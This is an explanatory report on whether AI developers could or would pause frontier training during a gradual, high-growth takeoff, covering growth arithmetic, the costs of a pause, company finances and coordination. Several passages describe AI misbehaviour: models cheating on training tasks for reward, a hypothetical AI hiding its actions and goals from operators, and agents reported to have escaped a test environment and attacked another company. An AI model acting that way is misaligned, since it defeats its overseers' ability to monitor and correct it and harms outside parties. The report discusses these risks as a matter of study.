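# Could AI Developers Pause During a Gradual, High-Growth Takeoff, and What Would Make Them?

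## What a slow takeoff is, and what a pause would stop

An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last, how much warning there would be, and whether anyone could interrupt it. The job of interrupting it would fall first to frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models yet built, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

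The first question is whether these companies could stop while AI was making the economy grow several times faster than it does now. The second is what would make them stop. A company might be able to stop but see no reason to, or see the reason clearly but be unable to act on it because of pressure from investors, customers or rivals. Most people who want a stop want it to come before general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Rapid growth means companies would give up more by stopping, but a gradual takeoff gives people some years to notice that they should stop.

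### Christiano's definition

The usual definition of a gradual takeoff comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who proposed it in 2018. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Economists already estimate world output, the value of everything that people and firms produce in a year, so this measure avoids an argument over what counts as intelligence. A longer version, which Daniel Kokotajlo reproduces in a study for the research group AI Impacts, also requires that the four-year interval be complete and that the same pattern hold at other scales, so that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.

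The four-year interval must be complete before the one-year doubling starts. If the two could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles (so long as the economy does not shrink in the other three years).

If world output grows by 10%, 16%, 22% and 29% in successive years, it doubles in four years, since 1.10 × 1.16 × 1.22 × 1.29 is just over 2. If growth later reaches 100% in a single year, the takeoff was slow. The takeoff is fast if growth instead stays at 3% until the year in which output doubles. In Christiano's picture of the fast case, growth went from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

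He argued that the two camps disagree mainly about the world before superintelligence (AI far more capable than the ablest people), and that in a slow takeoff AI affects that world more, and sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this framing in 2021. Yudkowsky held that the world might end while economic growth was still near its ordinary rate.

Economic output is also an indirect measure of AI progress. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the economics of automation, distinguishes how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level from how quickly its effect on the world increases. AI could improve gradually without its effect growing gradually. If regulation kept capable systems out of housing and medicine, as the forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* supposes, years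 of steady technical progress might barely show in world output. The economic measure is still useful for the question of a pause, because the money at stake is half of the problem and Christiano's definition puts it at the centre.

### How fast "slow" is

If output grows at a steady yearly rate g and doubles in n years, then (1 + g)ⁿ = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1. The right-hand column below converts each rate into years of growth at 3.1%, roughly the world's growth rate in 2026.

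| Time for output to double | Growth per year | One year at this rate equals, at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| About 23 years | 3.1% | 1 year |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.8 years |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 years |
| 2 years | 41% | 11.4 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 22.7 years |

The 3.1% figure is the International Monetary Fund's forecast from October 2026. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives it alongside growth of 3.5% in 2025 and a forecast of 3.4% for 2027. Growth was not much faster in the recent past, averaging 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, according to IMF data cited in *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (NCB Capital Markets). A slow takeoff would therefore require the world economy to grow at five or six times its normal rate for four years.

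Individual economies sometimes grow fast. The IMF expects Taiwan, which supplies the AI industry with chips, to grow by 10.7% in 2026, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28*. At that rate, an economy doubles in just under seven years. But Taiwan is small and sells to a world that is growing far more slowly. Christiano's four-year doubling would require the whole world economy to grow at nearly twice Taiwan's rate on average.

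Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, a rate at which it doubles every 35 years. One of the two debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* calculated that ten years of 20% growth would amount to about ninety years of progress at the twentieth-century pace. People living through a slow takeoff would see as much economic change in four years as 2% growth brings in a working lifetime.

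The word "slow" can mislead, because Christiano uses it to describe how smooth a takeoff is rather than how long it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for one lasting months or years, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. A takeoff that lasted a few years would be moderate on Bostrom's scale and could still be slow on Christiano's. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a forum post on the terminology, argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one.

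World output has usually grown smoothly in this sense. Kokotajlo searched estimates of output since prehistory for periods in which it doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years or fewer, and found only two candidates. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, less certain, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for those millennia are very rough. The Industrial Revolution was not a candidate, so it was slow by Christiano's test.

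By the same test, no takeoff has begun yet. AI already contributes to world growth, but mostly through spending on chips, data centres and power, which has run ahead of any widespread gain in productivity. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping world growth near 3%. So when developers paused parts of their work in 2026, the world economy was growing at its ordinary rate. Their conduct is evidence about what companies do when their own revenue is at stake, but nobody has yet had to decide whether to interrupt growth of 19%.

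### What a company can stop

Here, a pause means a deliberate, temporary stop to some stage of frontier development. It matters which stage, because a company can stop one and continue the others.

A developer first pretrains a language model on very large amounts of data. Pretraining alone can take months and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a 2024 interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The training that follows includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model towards those that score well. The company's own staff and outside bodies then test the model for safety. The company can use the finished model internally, to write code or run experiments, and can release it to the public, usually for money.

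These last two uses are the easiest to separate. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it would release a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, later that year, but did not. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claimed that the model was complete and had performed well, and that Anthropic had kept it back and used it to produce training data and judge outputs for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved significantly as a result. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, an article in Understanding AI, also cites Bloomberg's report that the model had simply fallen behind schedule, and adds a commercial reason for holding it back: large models cost more to run, and Anthropic charged five times as much for the previous Opus's output as for Sonnet's. If SemiAnalysis was right, Anthropic was using the model to build its next one while withholding it from the public, though not as a safety pause.

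That use inside the company may be the most important stage for anyone worried about takeoff. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. This can happen without any sales, so a ban on release would not stop it. Anthropic said in late 2026 that it would experiment with a narrower stop, waiting 14 days before it used a newly trained frontier model to help develop more powerful ones. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to IANS in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. During such a wait, the company could still sell the model and use it for safety research.

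Stopping pretraining has nearly the opposite effect, because it delays the next generation of models and leaves today's products on sale. When Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, smaller research projects continued, and the company had released two new models only three weeks before announcing the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary by Tech Trenches, notes that everything the company needed to sell that quarter arrived on time, and that nobody outside could see either the original date or the new one. The second point applies to pretraining at any company, whether or not the author's suspicions are right. Customers notice within hours if a promised model fails to appear, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a training run has started.

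Briefly pausing pretraining may therefore cost little at first and be hard to verify, while pausing sales is visible and reduces revenue immediately. A full pause would cover every stage, including the use of models for research, which outsiders see least.

### Who can decide

A company's executives are the lowest level at which anyone can decide on a pause. They control the training schedule and can change it in an afternoon, then reverse the change just as easily. The board of directors, which is above them, may give a committee the power to block a training run or a release. The committee can overrule the executives, but only on matters that its mandate covers and that somebody brings to its attention.

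Several companies can also agree to stop together, by a public pledge or a contract. A government can order a stop by law, which binds every developer under its jurisdiction, including those that would never have signed a pledge. Several governments can agree that each will stop its own developers. In a coordinated halt, all leading developers observe the same stop at the same time, by agreement or by law.

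A law that covered only the sale of AI products would give officials no say over a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are meant to close that gap by letting regulators block internal training and internal use, as well as commercial release, where they judge the risks unacceptable, as Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

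Much confusion in the public argument arises because people don't state the level at which a pause would apply. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same essay announces measures to slow his own company down. These positions are consistent, because delaying one company's pretraining run is a pause in the sense used here, while Amodei rejects stopping AI development as a whole. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to Anthropic or the United States pausing while China carries on, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes developers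 can build it safely, would apply even to a halt that everyone joined. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the work was safe.

Three more terms describe what might prompt such a decision. A warning shot is a harmful or frightening AI incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. A fire alarm is a signal that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act, so nobody looks foolish for acting. A trigger is a condition, named in advance or recognised at the time, that sets off a pause.

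One event could be all three, or only a warning shot. Suppose that an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers for a day. This is a warning shot because it frightens people and shows what such agents can do. It becomes a trigger if a company has promised to stop after an event of that kind, or if its executives decide on the spot that they must. It works as a fire alarm only if each developer can see that the others also take it as a reason to act. That can easily fail to happen, for instance if every company privately concludes that another company's model was at fault. A trigger can also be something other than an accident, such as a test score, or a company's failure to meet a security standard by the day training is due to begin.

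## The view that rapid growth would make a pause too costly

Executives may recognise a trigger for pausing and still not pause because it would cost too much. On one view, almost anyone would make that choice during a slow takeoff, because by the time the danger was clear, too many wages, pensions and public budgets would depend on AI continuing to improve.

### How people come to depend on the next model

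On this view, firms that use AI produce more because it does work more cheaply than the people they would otherwise pay. Developers earn more, and investors bid up their shares because they expect the next model to earn more still. Developers and their suppliers borrow against those expected earnings to build data centres. Workers take jobs building and running them, and governments plan their spending around the extra tax. A pause would then be costly even if every existing model stayed on sale, because lenders and shareholders have already paid for models that developers have yet to train.

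All these people have a reason to resist a stop, and many of them could act on it. Shareholders can sell, lenders can refuse to renew a loan, and ministers can overrule a regulator. If a developer stops anyway, its customers can move to a rival whose models are still improving. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this last point in November 2026, saying that a cautious company will lose out to competitors that disregard the risks unless the industry agrees on common safety rules.

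In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain it at all, which he called a trap. As evidence, he said American policymakers had largely rejected even measures he considered common sense, such as chip export controls and "judicious regulation", because there were trillions of dollars a year to be made. He imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build on them together earning about $3 trillion a year, assuming that all labour is worth $60 trillion a year and that AI supplies a quarter of it at a fifth of the cost. He thought investors might value such companies at $30 trillion. If their shares then fell by a tenth on news of a pause, people would lose $3 trillion of savings.

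In the same essay Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", but his main reason was competition, not the gains from growth. He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. Either competition or large enough gains could discourage a developer from pausing, even without the other.

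People who own no shares could also come to depend on AI growth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects that AI may permanently displace many workers, and suggests that governments could then pay them a long-term income from taxes on AI companies or capital gains. If a government did this, a pause would reduce its tax revenue, but few of the displaced workers would get their jobs back, since existing models could still do the work. The people AI had harmed most might then oppose a pause as firmly as shareholders would.

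People who debate takeoff online have made a similar argument about whole countries. Rules that hold back new technology may survive when growth is 2% or 3%, because a country gives up little by keeping them, but few would survive if dropping them meant growth of 20% or 30%. Some countries would drop theirs first, and the rest would follow when they saw themselves falling behind. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 19% a year while the other grows at 3%, the first will be 78% larger after four years and able to spend more on its military.

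This argument is a stronger reason to expect countries to use AI than to expect them to refuse to pause. A government could let builders and hospitals use every model already on the market and still forbid anyone to train a more powerful one. It would fall behind a rival only by the growth that the rival's newer models added, which might be a small part of the 19% in the first year or two.

### What a year's pause would cost

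Suppose the world produces $120 trillion of goods and services a year, a round figure for 2026 at market prices, ignoring inflation. Suppose also that all leading developers pause for one year during a slow takeoff, which cuts world growth from 19% to 10%.

| Growth over the year | Increase in output | Output at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (about today's rate) | $3.6 trillion | $123.6 trillion |
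| 19% (no pause) | $22.8 trillion | $142.8 trillion |
| 10% (pause) | $12.0 trillion | $132.0 trillion |

The pause costs $10.8 trillion in its first year, or 7.6% of what the world would otherwise have produced. If growth then returns to 19%, output in every later year is still 7.6% below what it would have been without the pause. The annual loss in dollars rises as the economy grows, to $12.9 trillion in the second year and $18.2 trillion in the fourth. Over four years, the losses total about $57 trillion, nearly half of what the world now produces in a year.

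The same loss looks much smaller when measured as a delay. An economy growing at 19% a year grows by the lost amount in about five and a half months, so people would reach each later level of income that much later. During the pause, output would still grow about three times as fast as it does now.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that growth falls to 10%, which is only an illustrative figure. A short halt to pretraining might barely reduce growth in its first year, because firms would still be learning to use the models they had, but a collapse in data-centre construction could push growth well below 10%. The second is that the world never catches up. If chipmakers kept working during the pause and developers resumed with better hardware, growth might be faster afterwards than it would have been without the pause. Growth of about 29% in the following year would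 return output to its old path, and the whole cost would be the first year's $10.8 trillion. The calculation also leaves out any harm the pause prevented, which economists weigh against lost output in their models of growth and risk.

### The stakes in late 2026

The developers' accounts already show some of this dependence. Anthropic's run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reached $81 billion on 31 October 2026. That was $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to the company filing reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its actual revenue for the third quarter was $16.96 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

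The figures for OpenAI are less certain. In September, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) reported an estimate of nearly $70 billion from unnamed sources. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* later put the September figure at roughly $50 billion. It explained that investors had taken August's $40 billion and added the 70% growth that OpenAI had reported to them, although OpenAI doesn't calculate annualised revenue the way Anthropic does. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so outsiders can't confirm either number. After the correction, shares in Nvidia, Oracle, CoreWeave and other AI-related companies fell. This is a small example of the dependence that the argument predicts, since investors marked down several companies on news of OpenAI's sales.

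Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 was the largest on record. It raised $81.3 billion, and the company was raising another $26 billion privately, Khaleej Times reports. The price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and restricted stock, or $1.1 trillion without them. The higher figure is more than 18 times the October revenue run rate, so buyers were paying mostly for revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn. The research firm New Constructs was less optimistic and had valued the company at $150 billion, according to Business Today.

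Anthropic has also promised to spend about $900.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). That is eleven years of revenue at the October rate. Unless the payments stretch over decades, Anthropic can make them only if its sales grow a great deal. Investing News Network's *Anthropic Starts Marketing Shares Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing capacity bought under short-term contracts.

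AI spending also matters to the American economy, though people disagree about how much. The government first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that business investment grew at a rate of 12.7%, and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%. In late November the government raised its estimate of overall growth to 4.3%. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a post on a market blog, attributes roughly half of that growth to business investment and claims that AI accounts for 65% of American growth.

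The 65% figure is hard to accept, partly because America imports so much of the equipment. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, statisticians add the price to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so the purchase itself adds nothing to measured output. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, quotes analysts at Euler who calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter. Kommersant's conclusion that AI investment is holding growth back goes too far in the other direction, because statisticians also add the same equipment under investment or inventories.

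Estimates for 2025 are lower, and they differ for similar reasons. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the measured contribution of AI investment to that year's growth at 0.4%. 余's *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*, a Chinese-language summary of Barron's figures, attributes 37% of growth in the first nine months to AI-related spending, or nearly 0.8 points of a 2.1% growth rate. That count includes software and research of every kind, much of it unrelated to AI.

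In a footnote to his January essay, Amodei describes data-centre construction as investment in anticipation of later growth from AI. For now, a pause would therefore threaten growth mostly by making investors doubt the need for more data centres. Those doubts could affect much of the economy. Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* notes that technology firms have borrowed huge sums for AI over the past year. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that consumer spending also depends on AI, through the stock market. After inflation, the total wage bill rose by only 0.6% over the year, while consumption grew at a rate of 3.8%, so richer households were probably spending their stock-market gains. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics expects growth in 2027 to be "increasingly reliant" on a boom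 in capital spending, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026).

It would be natural for a government in this position to oppose any slowdown, and Amodei thinks the American government already leans that way. He argues that data-centre spending ties the government's political interests to the financial interests of large technology companies, and he sees the results in the government's support for extreme anti-regulatory policies and the companies' reluctance to criticise it. This is his inference about officials' motives. UA.News reports that President Trump responded sceptically to calls for a slowdown in September 2026, but he could have had other reasons, such as rivalry with China or a general dislike of regulation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a reason unrelated to growth when he attacked Anthropic in 2025, accusing the company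 of stirring up fear to shape the rules to its own advantage.

### The case that the growth is worth having

So far, this report has treated lost growth as a pressure that might stop people from pausing when they should. Some people think developers would be right to keep going, because growth on this scale would cure diseases and lift people out of poverty.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, bases the medical half of this case on his own life. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent even a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to six million more deaths, though nobody could identify the victims afterwards.

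The estimate assumes that a year without new frontier models delays every cure by a year. The delay would often be shorter, because researchers could keep using existing models and because the slowest steps in medicine come after a drug is designed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and he worries that too many AI-designed drugs will overload it. If regulators are already the bottleneck, getting drug candidates to them a few months sooner saves few lives. A government that wanted cures quickly might gain more by reforming its drug regulator than by opposing a pause.

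The argument from poverty depends on who receives the growth. At 19% a year, a poor family's income would double in four years if it kept pace with world output, and a delay of even five months would matter to them. But Amodei himself warns of a world stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", in which sharing the gains is much harder than producing them. If most of the extra output went to the owners of AI companies, the poor would lose much less from a pause.

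Amodei still thinks that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make their systems safer, and he does not conclude that they should go as fast as they can. Anyone who expects AI to save millions of lives a year has a strong reason to make sure it arrives safely, because a catastrophe would mean losing the cures too. The medical argument is therefore stronger against a pause that achieves nothing than against a short one that makes AI safer.

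### What the deciders would lose

The weakest step in the argument from stakes is the assumption that a huge total loss would be a huge loss to the people who decide whether to pause. The $10.8 trillion loss in the worked example is more than 130 times Anthropic's run rate, but nearly all of it would fall on people who have no say in when a company trains its next model.

Anthropic's founders may be freer to stop because they are extremely rich. Dario Amodei owns 1.3% of the company, a stake worth about $19.8 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). All the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If a pause halved the share price, Amodei would lose nearly $10 billion on paper, but the fifth he means to keep would fall only from about $4 billion to $2 billion. The founders also sold more than 23 million shares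 in the offering, as WGCU reports in *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), for about $2 billion in cash.

Anthropic's largest outside investors stand to lose more but have less power over whether to pause. At the offer price, Alphabet's stake was worth around $149 billion and Amazon's $159 billion, but both hold non-voting stock, according to Financial Express. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance public safety against shareholders' returns. Amodei, the company's chief executive, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though he is describing his own record.

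Investors may not punish a short pause. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares had lost 26.5% in the four days after the offering, and finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributes the rise to a wider rebound in AI stocks, so the rise should not be credited to the delay. The recovery continued, and by 3 December the company's market value was about $1.63 trillion, as CNA reports in *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. It was $1.1 trillion at the offer price. At most, this shows that a six-week delay, with every product still on sale, did not frighten investors enough to stop the rally.

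Governments would lose more from a pause than any company would, because they are responsible for jobs and tax receipts across the whole economy. Yet growth has not made the American government popular. When the first estimate of third-quarter growth came out, days before the midterm elections, Reuters reported that households were gloomy about the economy and Trump's approval ratings were at a record low. Voters whose wages have barely risen have little reason to defend the AI boom, and Amodei sees a public backlash against AI forming. This could change if governments paid people an income from AI profits.

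Defenders of the argument have two good replies. One is that executives care about their company's position as well as their own wealth. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, by Amodei's estimate in WPXI, so a company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead over everyone. In September 2026 Amodei was willing to let outside evaluators into Anthropic whatever its rivals did, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that every part of his plan that involved slowing down depended on other companies or governments. In November Anthropic would commit to no more than six weeks alone. If all the leading developers stopped together, none would lose its place, and Amodei says that developers would keep their commercial advantage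 under coordinated pacing. The world would still lose whatever growth the halt prevented.

The other reply is that developers may have debts and contracts they must honor. A founder with $20 billion can afford to give up the next $10 billion, but a company that has promised to spend $900 billion on computing power needs the revenue to pay for it. Executives who would accept a lower share price may not be willing to risk bankruptcy. This pressure hardly affects a six-week pause, but it could prevent a pause of a year or more, and it increases with every long contract a developer signs before the danger is clear.

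## The view that a gradual takeoff would make a pause easier

Some people expect a gradual takeoff to make a pause easier because everyone else can see AI go wrong during the years when developers are signing those contracts. They also argue that a pause would cost less than it seems to, that the leading companies might welcome one, and that people who are growing rich quickly have more reason to be careful.

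### Early systems show their faults

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that there should be some warning. A bad version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, so somebody usually builds the bad version first. If a bad version of general AI is nearly as useful as a good one, people will put it to work, and it will change the world before the good one exists. He expected AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that could raise it to 100%. He thought that by the time the stronger systems arrived, strange things would already be happening and everyone would probably be alarmed.

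Engineers could then study faults in systems too weak to do great harm. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a research group, gives an example in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks companies often train models on some coding tasks that nobody can solve in the intended way, so a model earns its reward only by cheating. Developers look for these tasks and remove them, but the work isn't their highest priority while they are racing each other. In this case, engineers know the fault and the remedy but lack time.

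The argument depends on the earlier, worse versions of AI being useful. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons were an exception, and he thinks the best objection is that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had almost no effect on the world. He answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will build AI to be useful at every stage. When the two debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky was unpersuaded, objecting that chimpanzees have no partial versions of human achievements, such as spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon.

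The faults must also stay visible as systems improve, which is harder to count on. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators. It would expect to be caught if it misbehaved, so it would do nothing suspicious, and the operators would be pleased with it. An AI that could hide everything would act. Kokotajlo similarly worries that capable models could acquire bad goals and conceal them until they no longer need to. Early systems are therefore good evidence about carelessness and cheating, but much weaker evidence about skilled, deliberate deception.

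Some evidence has come even earlier than Christiano's argument requires. In July 2026, while world growth was still ordinary, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo says the incident combined kinds of behaviour that people had already seen separately. Such incidents may not lead anyone to act, and Yudkowsky cited the slow response to Covid as a reason for doubt. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is likelier to go well but not unambiguously safer.

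### Existing models would keep working

Existing models would stay on sale during a halt to training, and economic output would keep rising as more firms adopted them. A one-year pause might therefore cost less in its first year than the $10.8 trillion estimated earlier. That estimate assumed, for illustration only, that world growth would fall from 19% to 10%.

A simulation by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests a smaller fall. It compared a world in which AI only ever assists people with one in which autonomous AI can replace them completely. Annual growth was higher in the autonomous world, by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. Suppose a pause lowers growth by that difference for a year, after which growth returns to 19%.

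| Growth during the pause | Output lost in the first year | Output lost over four years | Delay in reaching later incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the original assumption) | $10.8 trillion | $57 trillion | 5.4 months |
| 15.2% (RAND's average difference) | $4.6 trillion | $24 trillion | 2.2 months |
| 16.4% (RAND's median difference) | $3.1 trillion | $17 trillion | 1.5 months |

This is a loose use of RAND's numbers, because RAND compared two hypothetical worlds rather than one world before and after a halt. It also assumed that advanced AI would be safe and described its result as an upper bound on the economic gain.

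A longer pause would cost more per year, since firms would gradually run out of new uses for existing models. If growth fell to 16% in the first year of a three-year pause, 13% in the second and 10% in the third, output would end up 14% lower than without the pause. But people would reach each later level of income only about eleven months later than they would have without the pause.

All of this assumes the models already on sale are very good. Kokotajlo guesses that if AI progress stopped now, today's models would still transform the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. But world growth averaged only 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, while the internet was spreading. Economists' forecasts for AI are mostly modest too. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites several earlier studies that expect AI to add roughly 1.5 percentage points a year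 to labour productivity growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a survey of such estimates, includes figures ranging from 0.15% from the Penn Wharton Budget Model to 30% from the research group Epoch.

A halt in 2026 would therefore probably leave growth much nearer to 4% than to 15%, but it would not give up 19% growth, because that growth has not begun. In a slow takeoff, the models on sale when the pause started would already have raised growth to 19%, and many firms would have barely started using them. Existing models therefore make a late pause more affordable than an early one, which is awkward for anyone who wants developers to stop well before general AI.

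How much growth a pause would prevent also depends on what it restricts. In an online debate about pausing, one participant predicted growth comfortably above 5% a year even if AI became no more intelligent after 2027, because engineers would keep adapting it to robots. His opponent was very sceptical, and pointed out that many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which developers also need to train robots. A rule against training more capable general models would allow much of the predicted growth, but a rule against making chips would not.

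### Plan A

The most detailed attempt to combine a slowdown with rapid growth is *AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and to check each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* calls this policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In one gradual-takeoff scenario, developers slowly approach AI that matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. They reach it in the mid-2030s, then stop improving it for several years but keep making more copies. Kokotajlo compares these copies to a population of workers, which can double once or twice a year because it grows as fast as factories can produce chips and robots. At first the new workers can do only desk jobs and make up a small part of the economy. Once they outnumber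 people and can also do physical work, the whole economy grows nearly as fast as their population.

By 2032 or 2033, output in the scenario is growing by about 85% a year, more than four times the rate needed to double it in four years. Governments find this destabilising and limit growth to about one doubling a year. They issue a fixed number of permits for computing power and robots, which companies can trade, and pay citizens an income from the proceeds. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. According to a footnote in the scenario, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year.

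These figures come from an economic model, and even sympathetic readers doubt them. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the policy, expects growth of 30% to 60% a year under the restrictions its author thinks likely. The reviewer also thinks robot permits would cost more than the roughly $200,000 each that the scenario assumes, and slow growth more. Even at 30%, though, the economy would double in under three years.

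A more serious limitation is that in Plan A the full stop comes only after developers have built AI as good as the best experts, which is already general AI. Kokotajlo's comparison with the internet is a better guide than Plan A's growth figures to a pause at a weaker level of AI, since those figures are of little use there.

Plan A suggests how growth could help governments keep to a pause. In the scenario, each American receives $45,000 in 2032, which the reviewer thinks would reduce some important political risks. The reviewer expects Plan S, the group's alternative in which governments ban nearly all AI research, to be less politically stable because the economy would grow much more slowly. People who depend on income from AI may oppose a halt that threatens that income but accept one that lets it keep rising. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and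 that people had to avoid the risks if they wanted the abundance.

The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that the same growth would give the world far more computing power during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, developers could race to superintelligence faster than if nobody had ever slowed down. Plan A would address this by letting each side destroy the computing power built since the deal. The reviewer adds that researchers would have learned more about controlling AI by then, so a faster race might not be more dangerous. Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

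### Why leading companies might want to slow down together

Developers may also have selfish reasons to pause. If each new model costs more than the last and rivals match it within months, a developer pays more each time for a brief lead. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), first published by The Conversation, notes that the leading companies have spent enormous sums on their existing models and must earn the money back. Good new training data is becoming harder to find, and data centres are hard to build fast enough. A pause would let the companies concentrate on profits and give them a convenient explanation if their models stopped improving.

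Suppose two developers each earn $50 billion a year from existing models, and training a new model costs $20 billion. If only one developer trains a new model, that developer takes $30 billion of sales from the other. The table shows what one developer has left after paying for training.

| | Rival trains a new model | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains a new model | $30 billion | $60 billion |
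| Developer waits | $20 billion | $50 billion |

Each developer earns more by training, whatever its rival does. But if both train, each ends up with $30 billion instead of the $50 billion it would keep if both waited. Both would gain from an agreement to wait, provided each could trust the other to honor it.

But in the example, a new model only moves customers between companies. If it also brought each developer $30 billion from new customers, both would have $60 billion after training, and neither would want the agreement. In a fast-growing economy, new models probably bring in many new customers. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October 2026 alone, which is hard to explain by customers leaving its rivals. The companies' joint interest in waiting is therefore strongest when training costs are rising faster than sales, but in a slow takeoff sales may well rise faster than training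 costs.

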